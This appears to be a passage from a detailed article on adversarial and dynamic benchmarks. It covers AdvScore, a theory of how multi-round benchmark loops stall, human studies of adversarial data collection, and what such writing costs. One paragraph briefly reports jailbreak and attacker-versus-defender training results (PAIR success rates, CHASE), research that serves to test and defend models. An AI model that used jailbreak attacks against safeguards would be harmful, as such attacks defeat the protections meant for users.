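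$$\mathrm{AdvScore}_j=\frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its questions. A positive score means that skilled people outperform skilled models.

Two questions about Georgia, adapted from Sung and colleagues, show how an item can stop being adversarial: "Who founded Tbilisi?" and "What is a capital of Georgia?", with an answer key for the second that accepts only Atlanta. The numbers in this example are invented. At first, both questions have $\theta=0$ and $\gamma=2$, skilled people have $\beta_H=1$, skilled models have $\beta_M=-0.5$, and two experts have skills of 1.5 and 2.5.

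| | People correct | Models correct | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | $\kappa$ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either question at first | 88% | 27% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Founder question, after models improve to $\beta_M=0.9$ | 88% | 86% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Capital question, after more people answer and $\gamma$ falls to 0.1 | 52% | 49% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The founder question was once a good test but has become easy for models as well as people. The capital question was never a good test because it turned out to be ambiguous, and many skilled people answer Tbilisi, which the key marks wrong. Both end with a score of 0.04. A benchmark's maintainers should retire either one, but they need to look at $\gamma$ or $\kappa$ to see why its score is low.

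The example also shows a problem with $\delta$, which is supposed to penalise ambiguity but is lower for the ambiguous question. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the formula predicts about 50% for every expert, so the experts appear to agree. The small margin and low $\kappa$ lower the score instead. The real datasets show the same pattern, with $\delta$ lowest in the dataset whose questions are least informative about skill.

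When $\gamma_j$ is positive, the sign of $\mu_j$ depends only on whether $\beta_H$ is larger than $\beta_M$, and both are the same for every question in a dataset. AdvScore therefore cannot show that some well-behaved questions in a dataset are still adversarial while others now favour models.

One question in Bamboogle, a set of two-step general-knowledge questions, asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, but its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that raw success rates can mislead. The more likely explanation is that models did better on Bamboogle as a whole, which pushed this question's score below zero too. AdvScore is more reliable for whole datasets than for single items.

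### Four datasets from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets, using answers from ten models. They report 9,347 human responses overall but also say they collected 10,391 for Bamboogle alone, so the exact total is unclear.

| Dataset | Margin $\mu$ | Disagreement $\delta$ | Informativeness $\kappa$ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
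| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

TrickMe, the set of Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues, was the most adversarial of the four datasets against the 2020 model. Its adversarial score fell sharply over the next four years but stayed positive. The scores for Bamboogle and FM2, a set of true and false claims that people wrote as a game, have been negative since 2022, so researchers can no longer use either dataset to show that people outperform models.

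AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues built themselves, had the highest score in 2024 and the smallest decline. In 2023, five experienced trivia writers produced 399 questions while watching several models, including DistilBERT and T5, try to answer them. Editors and expert players then removed the flawed questions, leaving 182. DistilBERT and T5 are far weaker than GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were among the models tested later, so the positive score is some evidence that carefully written questions can transfer from weak models to much stronger ones.

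The early part of the trend is less certain. The 2020 figure comes from a single system, DPR, which finds relevant passages and is not a general language model. AdvQA did not exist until 2023, so its scores for earlier years show how older models would have done on it. Its writers also knew that their prizes would depend on AdvScore, which may have helped AdvQA rank first.

No model in the study is newer than 2024, so these scores cannot show whether AdvQA or TrickMe is still adversarial in 2026. Updating them would take fairly little work, because the human answers can be reused and only the new models would need testing.

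## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds

The builders of dynamic benchmarks wanted each round to produce better models as well as harder tests. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of predictions that change the data later models learn from, describes this as a hope that models would improve steadily by learning from their mistakes. Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds, which is too few to show whether such progress lasts. Since then, one group has developed a mathematical theory of the loop, and another has run it for twenty rounds.

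### The loop as a mathematical model

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, reduce the loop to a few operations on probability distributions. Let $D$ be the distribution of all the inputs that matter for a task. The risk of a model $h$ on any distribution $P$ is the probability that it mislabels an item from $P$:

$$R_P(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h(x)\neq y\big]$$

Training rarely finds the best possible model, so the theory treats model builders as an approximate risk minimiser. Given a distribution, they return a model whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest risk of any available model. Suppose for now that every label is correct and some available model makes no errors. Each new model then has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on the data it was trained on.

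Shirali and colleagues call the usual loop a path design:

1. Train a model $h_0$ on the starting data $D_0$.
2. Have people find the inputs that the latest model $h_t$ gets wrong. Call the distribution of these errors $\bar D_t$.
3. Mix the starting data and all the error sets so far in equal parts to get $D_{t+1}$.
4. Train $h_{t+1}$ on the mixture and return to step 2.

This picture is more favorable than real data collection. It assumes that people find every kind of error, in the right proportions, and that the amount of data is unlimited. If the loop stalls even under these conditions, better crowdworkers will not fix the problem.

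Even when a model's risk $\varepsilon$ on $D$ seems low enough, the few inputs it gets wrong could be the ones that matter most in use. The theoretical question is therefore whether the loop can push the risk far below $\varepsilon$.

### What three rounds guarantee

With perfect training ($\varepsilon=0$), three rounds are enough to produce three models whose majority vote is always right. The second model learns from data that includes all of the first model's errors, so it repeats none of them. The third model likewise repeats none of the first two models' errors. At most one of the three is therefore wrong on any input.

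When training is imperfect, a new model can repeat some of the previous model's mistakes. Suppose training allows an error rate of up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the first model misses 100 of 1,000 questions. The next round gives equal weight to the original 1,000 questions and the 100 missed ones. The second model can still miss 18 of those 100, because its error rates of 1.8% on the full set and 18% on the missed questions average 9.9%, which is within the limit.

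In general, the second model can repeat a share of up to $2\varepsilon$ of the first model's errors, since they make up half its data. The first model misses at most $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, so the two share errors on at most $2\varepsilon^2$. The same reasoning gives $3\varepsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\varepsilon^2$ for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models do, so if the starting data match $D$,

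$$R_D(\text{vote})\leq 2\varepsilon^2+3\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^2=11\varepsilon^2$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit on error after three rounds is $11\times0.1^2=0.11$, which is worse than the 0.1 that a single model already guarantees. Theorists usually ignore the constant and call this an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, which would suggest an error of about 0.01. The proof is somewhat loose because it counts each model's error allowance more than once. Counting it only once lowers the limit to $6\varepsilon^2$, or 0.06. The guarantee is much more useful when models are already good. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, even the looser limit is 0.0011.

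The theorem's guarantee also covers only the vote among all the models, while builders normally release just the latest one. A third of that model's data is the original data, so it could miss up to 30% of ordinary questions and still average 10% error across all its data. Something similar happened when Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on adversarial questions and its score on ordinary ones fell.

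### Why later rounds guarantee nothing more

Shirali and colleagues also prove that the vote can end up with a risk of at least $\varepsilon^2/8$, however many rounds the loop runs. Their proof constructs a bad case, which works out as follows when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

In an example with 800 equally common inputs, 20 successive models each miss 20. One of the missed inputs is the same every time, and the other 19 are new. The shared input is 5% of each error set, so it never makes up more than 5% of the training data. A model that is allowed to get 10% of that data wrong can keep missing the shared input indefinitely. Any vote among the models also misses it, because they all do, so the vote's error stays at $1/800$, or 0.125%.

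Later models can also repeat mistakes that earlier rounds had corrected. After 20 rounds, each old error set makes up less than 5% of the mixture, so the next model can fail on the first model's entire error set again, along with the shared input, and still have an average error below 10%. The cycle can then repeat indefinitely. Shirali and colleagues compare this with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they train on new material.

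They conclude that three rounds are optimal and that more "might not be helpful", but this holds only for the order of the error. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, they prove that the error after three rounds is at most 11% and that in the worst case it never falls below 0.125%. Later rounds could still reduce the error substantially without contradicting either theorem. The lower limit also describes the worst sequence of models that the rules allow, and the proof doesn't show that real training tends to produce it.

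One way around the limit is to give extra weight to individual inputs that several models have missed, as in boosting, an older method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Under the theory's assumptions, the error after $t$ rounds is at most $e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2t/2}$, which for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is below 1% after 15 rounds. Shirali and colleagues consider this approach impractical because it requires recalculating the weight of every possible input and may require sampling from $D$ directly.

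### Random labels crowd out the rest

The results so far assume a correct answer key. Suppose instead that a share $\delta$ of all items have labels no better than a coin toss, perhaps because the items are ambiguous. No model can learn these labels, so every model is marked wrong on about half of these items.

Suppose $\delta$ is 10% and the first model makes real errors on 2% of all items. It also disagrees with the answer key on half of the coin-toss items, or 5% of all items, so about 71% of its apparent errors are noise. If the items with apparent errors are mixed equally with the original data, coin-toss items make up 41% of the next round's data, about four times their original share.

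Shirali and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, items without right answers make up a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$. Models that learn from this mixture may then do worse on the items that do have right answers.

Better models make the problem worse. If real errors fall from 2% to 0.5% while the coin-toss items stay at 10%, noise accounts for 91% of the apparent errors. The theory leaves out verification, which is the obvious defence. In practice, verifiers discard many ambiguous items but miss some with wrong answers, and the expert exams built against today's strongest models have contained many such items.

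Label noise does much less harm to ordinary benchmarks than to adversarial ones. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarises work by Hardt's group, reports a proof that builders with unreliable annotators should collect just one label per item and label more items instead. Suppose two models answer 90% and 80% of clean items correctly, and a tenth of the test has coin-toss labels. They score 86% and 77%, so the better model still ranks first. The noise affects both models similarly because it was chosen independently of them. Adversarial selection accumulates noise because it keeps items that models appear to get wrong, including mislabelled ones.

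### A vote of votes

Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a better guarantee. It runs three rounds and takes the majority vote of the resulting models. It then mixes that vote's errors with the original data and runs three more rounds from there. It repeats this step once more and takes a majority vote of the three votes, using nine models in total.

The first vote has an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The second vote repeats at most a share of order $\varepsilon$ of those errors, so the combined error is at most of order $\varepsilon^3$. The error reaches this order in the worst case, so a second layer of voting does not always square the error again to $\varepsilon^4$.

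| Error of each fitted model | Proved limit, three rounds ($11\varepsilon^2$) | Proved limit, nine rounds ($543\varepsilon^3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |

With the constants included, the nested design has a better guarantee than three plain rounds only when each model's error is already below about 2%. At 1%, it halves the error limit but takes three times as many rounds. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than any published project has run. Teams cannot save time by working in parallel because they might all find the same weaknesses.

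### Simulated loops

The bad case in the proof could be too contrived to occur in practice. To check, Shirali and colleagues simulated the path design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 items from SNLI. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. In each round, they trained a network from a new random start and gave more weight to items that earlier networks had missed.

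The simulation ran 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on the NLI items, for 20 or more rounds each time. In both cases, the vote's average error levelled off above zero.

The runs also resembled the bad case in a measurable way. For every pair of networks, Shirali and colleagues calculated what share of their common errors the vote also got wrong. In the theoretical bad case, this share is 100%. A higher share early in a run went with a higher final error, with a correlation of 0.46 for photographs and 0.68 for NLI. The vote's own early error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.18 and −0.27 that could easily be chance. (This undercuts their remark that good runs stay good and bad ones stay bad.)

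These simulations are modest evidence about real benchmarks. The networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the first ones labelled 73% and 68% of their own training items correctly. The simulations also replaced human writers with software that reweighted a fixed pool of items, whereas a person who finds a weakness can write new examples of it.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used human writers. Twenty rounds of a benchmark as broad as Adversarial NLI would have taken years, so they limited the task to ten passages from old books in Project Gutenberg, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. With so little material, a model could improve noticeably in a day, about the length of each round.

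Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or did not. There were three separate groups:

- One group wrote without a model.
- One group wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, already fine-tuned on three large NLI datasets.
- One group wrote against the same RoBERTa at first, but Wallace and colleagues retrained it after every round on everything that group had written.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round and 11,000 in all. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned a bonus whenever the model got a statement wrong and other workers confirmed the label. At least three of these verifiers labelled each statement. If they disagreed, two more joined them, and the statement stayed only if four of the five agreed.

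The third group's statements became visibly harder. In round 20, a worker writing about Faraday without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which is true according to the passage, but the model got it wrong.

The verified error rate stayed roughly constant against the fixed model but fell against the updated one. Since new people kept attacking the updated model with new statements, the drop is good evidence that the model became more robust on these ten passages.

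### A test from outside the loop

To compare the three collections, Wallace and colleagues needed a test that favoured none of them. Three of the researchers wrote 680 statements about the ten passages, and five outside specialists in NLI wrote another 320. They aimed to make the statements difficult and varied but did not check them against any model. One statement, which the passage supports, is that drums and pianos are similar because a drum's head and a piano's strings both vibrate. Another, which is false, is that a piano makes sound because its keys vibrate.

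Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each statement, and Wallace and colleagues dropped the 21 statements for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended answer. Five more labels per statement gave a human accuracy of 93.2%.

They then trained RoBERTa on each group's data up to each round. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements gave the best results. Accuracy from ordinary data then levelled off, while accuracy from adversarial data kept rising. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated model reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on statements written against the fixed model scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

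The table shows some reasons for the difference. ALBERT is a separate model that played no part in the writing.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements left after verification | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Similarity to the nearest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees no passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
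| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

People who wrote against the updated model produced longer and more varied statements. Statements written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, as one would expect if workers kept using the same tricks. The wording of both adversarial collections contained fewer clues to the answer, though a model could still guess well above chance without reading the passage. The adversarial data also helped ALBERT more than the ordinary data did, so its value was not specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT had scored 69.1% before training on any of these statements, and the gain from training on any of the three collections was much larger than the differences between them.

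The improvement did not extend beyond the ten passages. On the standard MNLI test and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts in NLI, all three final models did about as well as the RoBERTa model they started from. Even on the ten passages, the best model was almost nine points below people after training on about 700 statements per passage. Wallace and colleagues stopped because accuracy on held-out statements had begun to level off. Their results show that the benefits can continue well past three rounds, but not that they continue indefinitely.

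### Automated loops level off sooner

Several recent projects have run similar loops with software instead of human writers, mostly to make models safer or more reliable. Their gains usually shrink after two or three rounds.

*CHASE* (2026) pits an attacker model against a defender model that learns to refuse harmful requests. The defender's score for harmful compliance on attacks it had not trained against was 43% below its starting level after one round, 66% below after two and 76% below after three. In *EvoDefense* (2026), the success rate of the PAIR jailbreak program against a small Qwen model fell from 8.1% after one round of defence to 2.8% after two. Further rounds, up to ten, brought little further improvement, and another attack succeeded more often after five rounds (6.6%) than after two (4.4%).

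*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the loop to models that score other models' answers. The loop ended after two rounds because the attack program could no longer find answers that deserved a low score but received a high one. The scoring model may have become robust, or the program may have reached the limit of what it could find. A human writer or a better program might have found more such answers.

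*LoopTool* (2025) trains a model to use software tools by generating new practice tasks from its errors. Accuracy stopped improving by the second round and fell after the third, which the paper attributes to overfitting and to training data that no longer matched the model's behaviour. Accuracy also dropped significantly when the researchers skipped the label check, as expected from the label-noise theorem.

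The systems in these projects all stalled at errors far larger than the theorem's limit, so they must have stalled for more ordinary reasons. The projects therefore don't confirm that progress stops after three rounds.

### One round with random assignment

The writers, passages and models all changed between rounds in most of the human studies. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA, or without a model. All three groups wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

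The comparison used three training sets with the same number of questions, about 11,300 each, and the same mix of passages. If BERT failed two of the five adversarial questions about a passage, for example, those two went into the first set. Two questions drawn at random from the same five went into the second, whether or not BERT had failed them. Two ordinary questions about the same passage went into the third.

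The table shows the share of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the answer key after the model was trained on each set. The first three tests come from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo and colleagues). The fourth, DROP, was also written against a model. The others are ordinary datasets.

| Test | Only questions that BERT failed | Random sample of adversarial attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
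| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt on others. The pattern was strongest when BERT was the model being trained. In that case, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets. Adding the adversarial questions to a larger ordinary set narrowed the gap but gave no clear advantage on outside tests. When ELECTRA was both the model used to collect the adversarial questions and the model being trained, the benefit on the *Beat the AI* questions also disappeared.

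The middle column is the most useful for anyone building such a dataset. A random sample of the questions people wrote while trying to beat the model was generally better training data than only the questions that succeeded, so discarding the failed attempts throws away good questions.

### What selection by failure leaves out

Kaushik and colleagues also counted the kinds of questions people wrote. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the matching random sample of adversarial attempts and 50 in the set of questions that BERT answered incorrectly. The counts for "who" in the same three sets were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers asked about them less often, and the filter removed most of the date questions they did ask.

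Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned of this problem in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of skills a task requires. Filtering by failure can remove a necessary skill from the test because the source model already has it. If a later model is bad at dates, a test with hardly any date questions will not reveal it. They conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

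Their second objection concerns incentives. Such a test favours models unlike the source model, an advantage that Phang and colleagues (including Bowman) later measured. Developers could therefore choose different training data just so that their model makes different mistakes from the source model.

Bowman and Dahl want harder tests. An improvement from 80% to 81% and one from 98% to 98.1% both remove 5% of a model's errors, but they estimate that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. However, they object that adversarial selection makes a test harder by changing what it measures. They would rather start from ordinary crowdsourced items and have experts fill the gaps and remove artefacts.

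Bowman and Dahl expected adversarial collection to reduce variety, but in the twenty-round study the adversarial statements were more varied than the ordinary ones. This is only a partial answer to their objection, because Wallace and colleagues kept every verified statement for training, including those the model got right. Bowman and Dahl object to filtering a collection down to the model's failures, the step that removed most of the date questions in the randomised study.

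### How far the results conflict

Three groups got results that seem to conflict because they measured different things. One proved that progress can stop after three rounds, another saw it continue for twenty, and a third found that a single round can do harm.

The theorem sets a lower limit on error for the worst sequence of models that its rules allow. Even if each model has an error of 20%, that limit is only 0.5%. The best model in the twenty-round study still got 15.6% of the expert test wrong, so the theorem cannot explain why progress in that study was slowing. Shirali and colleagues present their theory as a causal explanation for the bottlenecks in earlier experiments. That claim goes too far, but the two risks it describes, repeated errors and growing noise, are real.

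Forgetting has also been hard to find in the human experiments. In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa's score on the first round's test kept rising as later rounds were added to its training data. Three rounds may be too few for old items to lose much influence on training, and Wallace and colleagues did not report how their final model did on each earlier round. Testing every new model on all past rounds, as Kiela and colleagues recommended, would reveal any forgetting.

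The two human studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Ordinary data was better than adversarial data in Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study, which had one round, and in the first four rounds of Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round study. Neither study found that adversarial data had a general benefit on ordinary tests from other sources. Adversarial data did better only when there was a lot of data about the same few passages. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per passage.

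The amount of data may matter more than the number of rounds, because the group that wrote against a fixed model also overtook the ordinary group by the end. Updating the model brought a further gain, but nobody has shown that this would hold across thousands of passages.

### Training data and test data

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial items as training data. The theory is about whether the loop leads to better models, and both human studies trained models on the new items and tested them on other data. A good result shows that models learned something from the items, but not that a score on those items ranks models fairly. The best evidence for adversarial training data comes from a test that experts wrote without a model.

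Bowman makes the same distinction in a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He considers adversarial collection promising for training, studying how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but he calls it "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets.

Bowman argues that absolute scores on these tests don't measure competence. Any person or model that makes mistakes or debatable judgements would score zero on a test made entirely of the items that drew them, so even a competent person could get 0%. He adds that the writing screen can bias borderline cases, because a writer who sees the model's answer to an ambiguous item can win by choosing the other label.

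The argument is weaker against a test that also keeps the items the source model got right. Such a test would be easier, but it would cover more of the task and penalise the source model less. In the randomised study, a random sample of adversarial attempts had twice as many date questions as the items the model got wrong.

A fairer use of adversarial writing in testing is what Bowman and Dahl call an adversarial competition. People attack several models separately and measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each. Because every model faces a fresh attack, none gains from being unlike an older one. The falling verified error rate in the twenty-round study is a measurement of this kind. An adversarial competition needs new human work for every model, whereas a fixed test set takes almost no effort to run again.

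## What human adversarial writing costs, and why the cost rises

Every round of a dynamic benchmark needs people to write items and other people to check them. As models improve, more of the writers' attempts fail, and the builders have to pay for the failures too.

### A simple cost model

Let $w$ be the cost of one attempt at an item. A share $u$ of attempts appear to fool the source model, and $k$ verifiers check each of these at a cost of $v$ per check. The verified error rate, $p$, counts only the attempts that also pass verification. Each kept item then costs

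$$C=\frac{w+u\,k\,v}{p}$$

Now separate the writing from the checking. If $s=p/u$ is the share of apparent successes that survive verification, then

$$C=\frac{w}{u\,s}+\frac{k\,v}{s}$$

When a model becomes harder to fool, $u$ falls and each kept item takes more writing. The cost of checking stays the same, because nobody verifies an attempt that the model got right. When more of the apparent successes turn out to be faulty, $s$ falls, and both writing and checking become more expensive.

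The cost rises faster as the error rate $p$ falls. A drop from 20% to 10% adds five attempts per kept item, while a drop from 2% to 1% adds fifty.

In Adversarial NLI, $u$ and $s$ both fell. The table covers only Wikipedia passages, because the third round also used other kinds of text.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that appeared to fool the model ($u$) | 29.68% | 16.59% | 14.79% |
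| Attempts that also passed verification ($p$) | 18.33% | 8.07% | 6.92% |
| Apparent successes that survived ($s$) | 62% | 49% | 47% |
| Attempts per kept item ($1/p$) | 5.5 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Mean tries reported | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified item | 199 | 355 | 337 |

Attempts per kept item rose by a factor of about 2.65. Writers fooled the model half as often, which accounts for a factor of 2.0, and the lower survival rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

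Nie and colleagues did not publish their pay rates, so this example uses invented figures of 15 cents per attempt, 10 cents per check, and an average of 2.5 checks per apparent success (two, plus a third to break ties). A kept item then costs $1.22 in the first round, $2.37 in the second and $2.70 in the third. Writing accounts for about 90% of the increase. The true increase was probably steeper, because they raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

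The reported numbers of tries are lower than the attempts per kept item, probably because they exclude passages on which the writer never succeeded. The reported mean of 3.4 for round 1 is also hard to reconcile with the limit of five tries per passage and the median of two. Even if half the items had taken two tries and the other half five, the mean would be only 3.5. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact values.

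Nie and colleagues write that both tries and time went up in later rounds, but the time per verified item fell slightly between rounds 2 and 3. Writers spent about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 46 in round 3. Practice may be one reason they got faster. If tries on the abandoned passages took equally long, a kept item required about 5 minutes of writing in round 1 and 11 or 12 minutes in each later round.

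### What crowdworkers' items cost in money

The teams that built three NLI datasets told Kiela and colleagues how much each item cost. Including validation, an item cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but closer to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI.

It is unclear whether the last price, $1.00, is an average over all submitted items or only over verified model errors. Writers submitted about 169,000 usable items, of which roughly 16,000 were verified errors. If the price covers all submitted items, the project cost about $169,000, or about $10.50 per verified error. If it covers only the verified errors, the total was about $16,000.

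Kiela and colleagues concede that dynamic benchmarks are expensive and expect the cost to rise with each round, but they argue that a benchmark that lasts longer may still be good value. An item that costs $1.00 has to stay useful about 1.6 times as long as an MNLI item to be equally good value. Adversarial NLI has probably managed that, since it still distinguishes between many models in 2026. An item that costs $10.50 would have to last 16 times as long, which is a much harder case to make.

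Nie and colleagues point out that failed attempts also have some value as training data. But when they compared equal amounts of data, models learned much more from verified errors than from unverified items. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified items scored no better than chance. Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study had more favourable results for failed attempts, but they mostly measured how well those attempts prepared a model for ordinary questions. For a test set, a failed attempt is useful only if the builders are willing to include items that the source model answered correctly.

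The price of ordinary benchmark questions has hardly changed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, offers native speakers $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer they contribute, with small bonuses for variety and for exams that are hard to convert. Contributors can take questions from existing exams and don't have to fool a model.

### A flat price per task

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues paid workers $2.00 per task to write up to five questions that beat the model. A task took an average of 552 seconds against BiDAF, 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa. Workers bore some of the cost of the stronger models because the pay per task stayed the same, which lowered their implied hourly wage from about $13 against BiDAF to about $10 against BERT and RoBERTa.

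As in Adversarial NLI, time rose sharply at first and then fell by about 5%. These figures are per task, and a worker could submit fewer than five questions in a task. If workers gave up sooner against RoBERTa, the time per question could have risen while the time per task fell.

The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each of its 36,000 questions. Test questions cost more than this average because other workers checked the 6,000 validation and test questions but not the 30,000 training questions.

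The project also had to find suitable writers. Of 1,386 workers who completed the training task, 752 qualified, and 99 later lost their qualification for poor work. The researchers reviewed a sample of each worker's tasks by hand. For a worker who had completed $n$ tasks, the sample size was

$$\lfloor 5\log_{10}(n)+1\rfloor$$

This means checking 6 of a writer's first 10 tasks but only 16 of the first 1,000, so a few prolific writers are much cheaper to supervise than many occasional ones. But a test written by a few people may reflect their habits. Bartolo and colleagues also tried restricting the work to people with Amazon's "Master" rating. Quality hardly changed, but the work came in almost 90% more slowly.

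### Three specialists time themselves

Kiela and colleagues predicted that linguists who know where models go wrong would become essential, because crowdworkers were finding fewer and fewer errors. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) gives an idea of the expertise and effort involved. All three researchers had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a workshop competition, sometimes alone and sometimes together, against a newer question-answering model than those in *Beat the AI*.

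They measured cost as person-time per success. If session $n$ lasts $t_n$ seconds with $a_n$ people in it, and the sessions produce $N$ successes in total, the cost is

$$E=\frac{\sum_n t_n a_n}{N}$$

The last column of the table divides this by the number of people, which gives the time on the clock.

| People in the session | Questions | Fooled the model | Person-time per success | Clock time per success |
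|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 74 minutes | 25 minutes |

Adding a second or third writer saved almost no time. Romero Diaz and colleagues describe pairs as almost as efficient as one person, but that holds only for elapsed time, and a pair paid by the hour would cost nearly twice as much. The researchers suspect that groups lost time arguing, since the three writers' predictions of which questions would fool the model agreed only weakly or moderately, though they found working in pairs less tedious.

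Even one specialist working alone took more than twice as long per success as crowdworkers in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, who took an estimated 11 or 12 minutes. The specialists' figure is from before verification, so the time per kept item would be higher. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. The specialist study was also small and did not randomize its sessions. Practice clearly mattered, since the share of solo questions that fooled the model was zero in the first session and 61% in the last.

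Some of the person-time spent per success was due to a flaw in the scoring. Dynabench used the same word-overlap rule as *Beat the AI*, so an incomplete answer could count as correct. One question asked what a film producer was working on, and the right answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model named the original film, and its answer was scored as correct. Ten of the 100 questions fooled the model but were not counted as successes. Counting them would raise the number of successes from 45 to 55 and cut the average person-time per success from 40 to 32 minutes.

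The writers exploited the model's tendency to give short answers. They asked for the "full location" of a television plot, where the correct answer was a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean, and the model left out the island. This is a real error, but the question mainly tests how much detail the model gives.

Many of their other successes were questions nobody would ask. One begins, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and the rest is more tangled. Romero Diaz and colleagues blame the format, which requires every answer to be a continuous span of words from the passage. A strong model can find most such answers, so writers resort to contorted grammar. The researchers suggest that the platform rate questions for naturalness. Otherwise, they expect this kind of dataset to drift toward long, unnatural questions.

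They also recommend hiring people who know the subject. They fooled the model with 4 of 4 science questions and 5 of 7 literature questions, but only 8 of 23 sports questions. Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference, but the sports passages were also full of lists and figures, which gave the writers less to work with.

### Large language models tempt writers into bad questions

Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), who ran the 2023 competition that produced the AdvQA questions, say in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* that the next generation of models made the writing harder again. They have no success rate from an earlier competition to compare with, so their claim that large language models are harder to defeat rests on what they saw writers do.

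Some writers made their questions vague. One asked for a film about one of the most popular icons in video games, but which icons are the most popular is a matter of opinion. Another asked about a song from 1987 with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", which describes many songs. A third asked what piece of clothing people wear underneath the shirt, and the answer varies by country. Both models and people will often miss the expected answers to such questions.

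It isn't always obvious whether a question is tricky or flawed. One question described a substance that can burn people as a gas, can cause vomiting in high doses, and is the main component of acid rain by weight. The answer is water. Sung and colleagues flagged the question as too unspecific because many substances fit the first two clues. But only water fits the last clue, so this looks like a fair question that many people would get wrong.

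Writers submitted 399 questions, and 184 reached the answering competition after editing. Eight human teams and four systems, including ChatGPT, then tried to answer them:

| | No system answered correctly | At least one system did |
|---|---|---|
| No human team answered correctly | 73 | 8 |
| At least one human team did | 90 | 13 |

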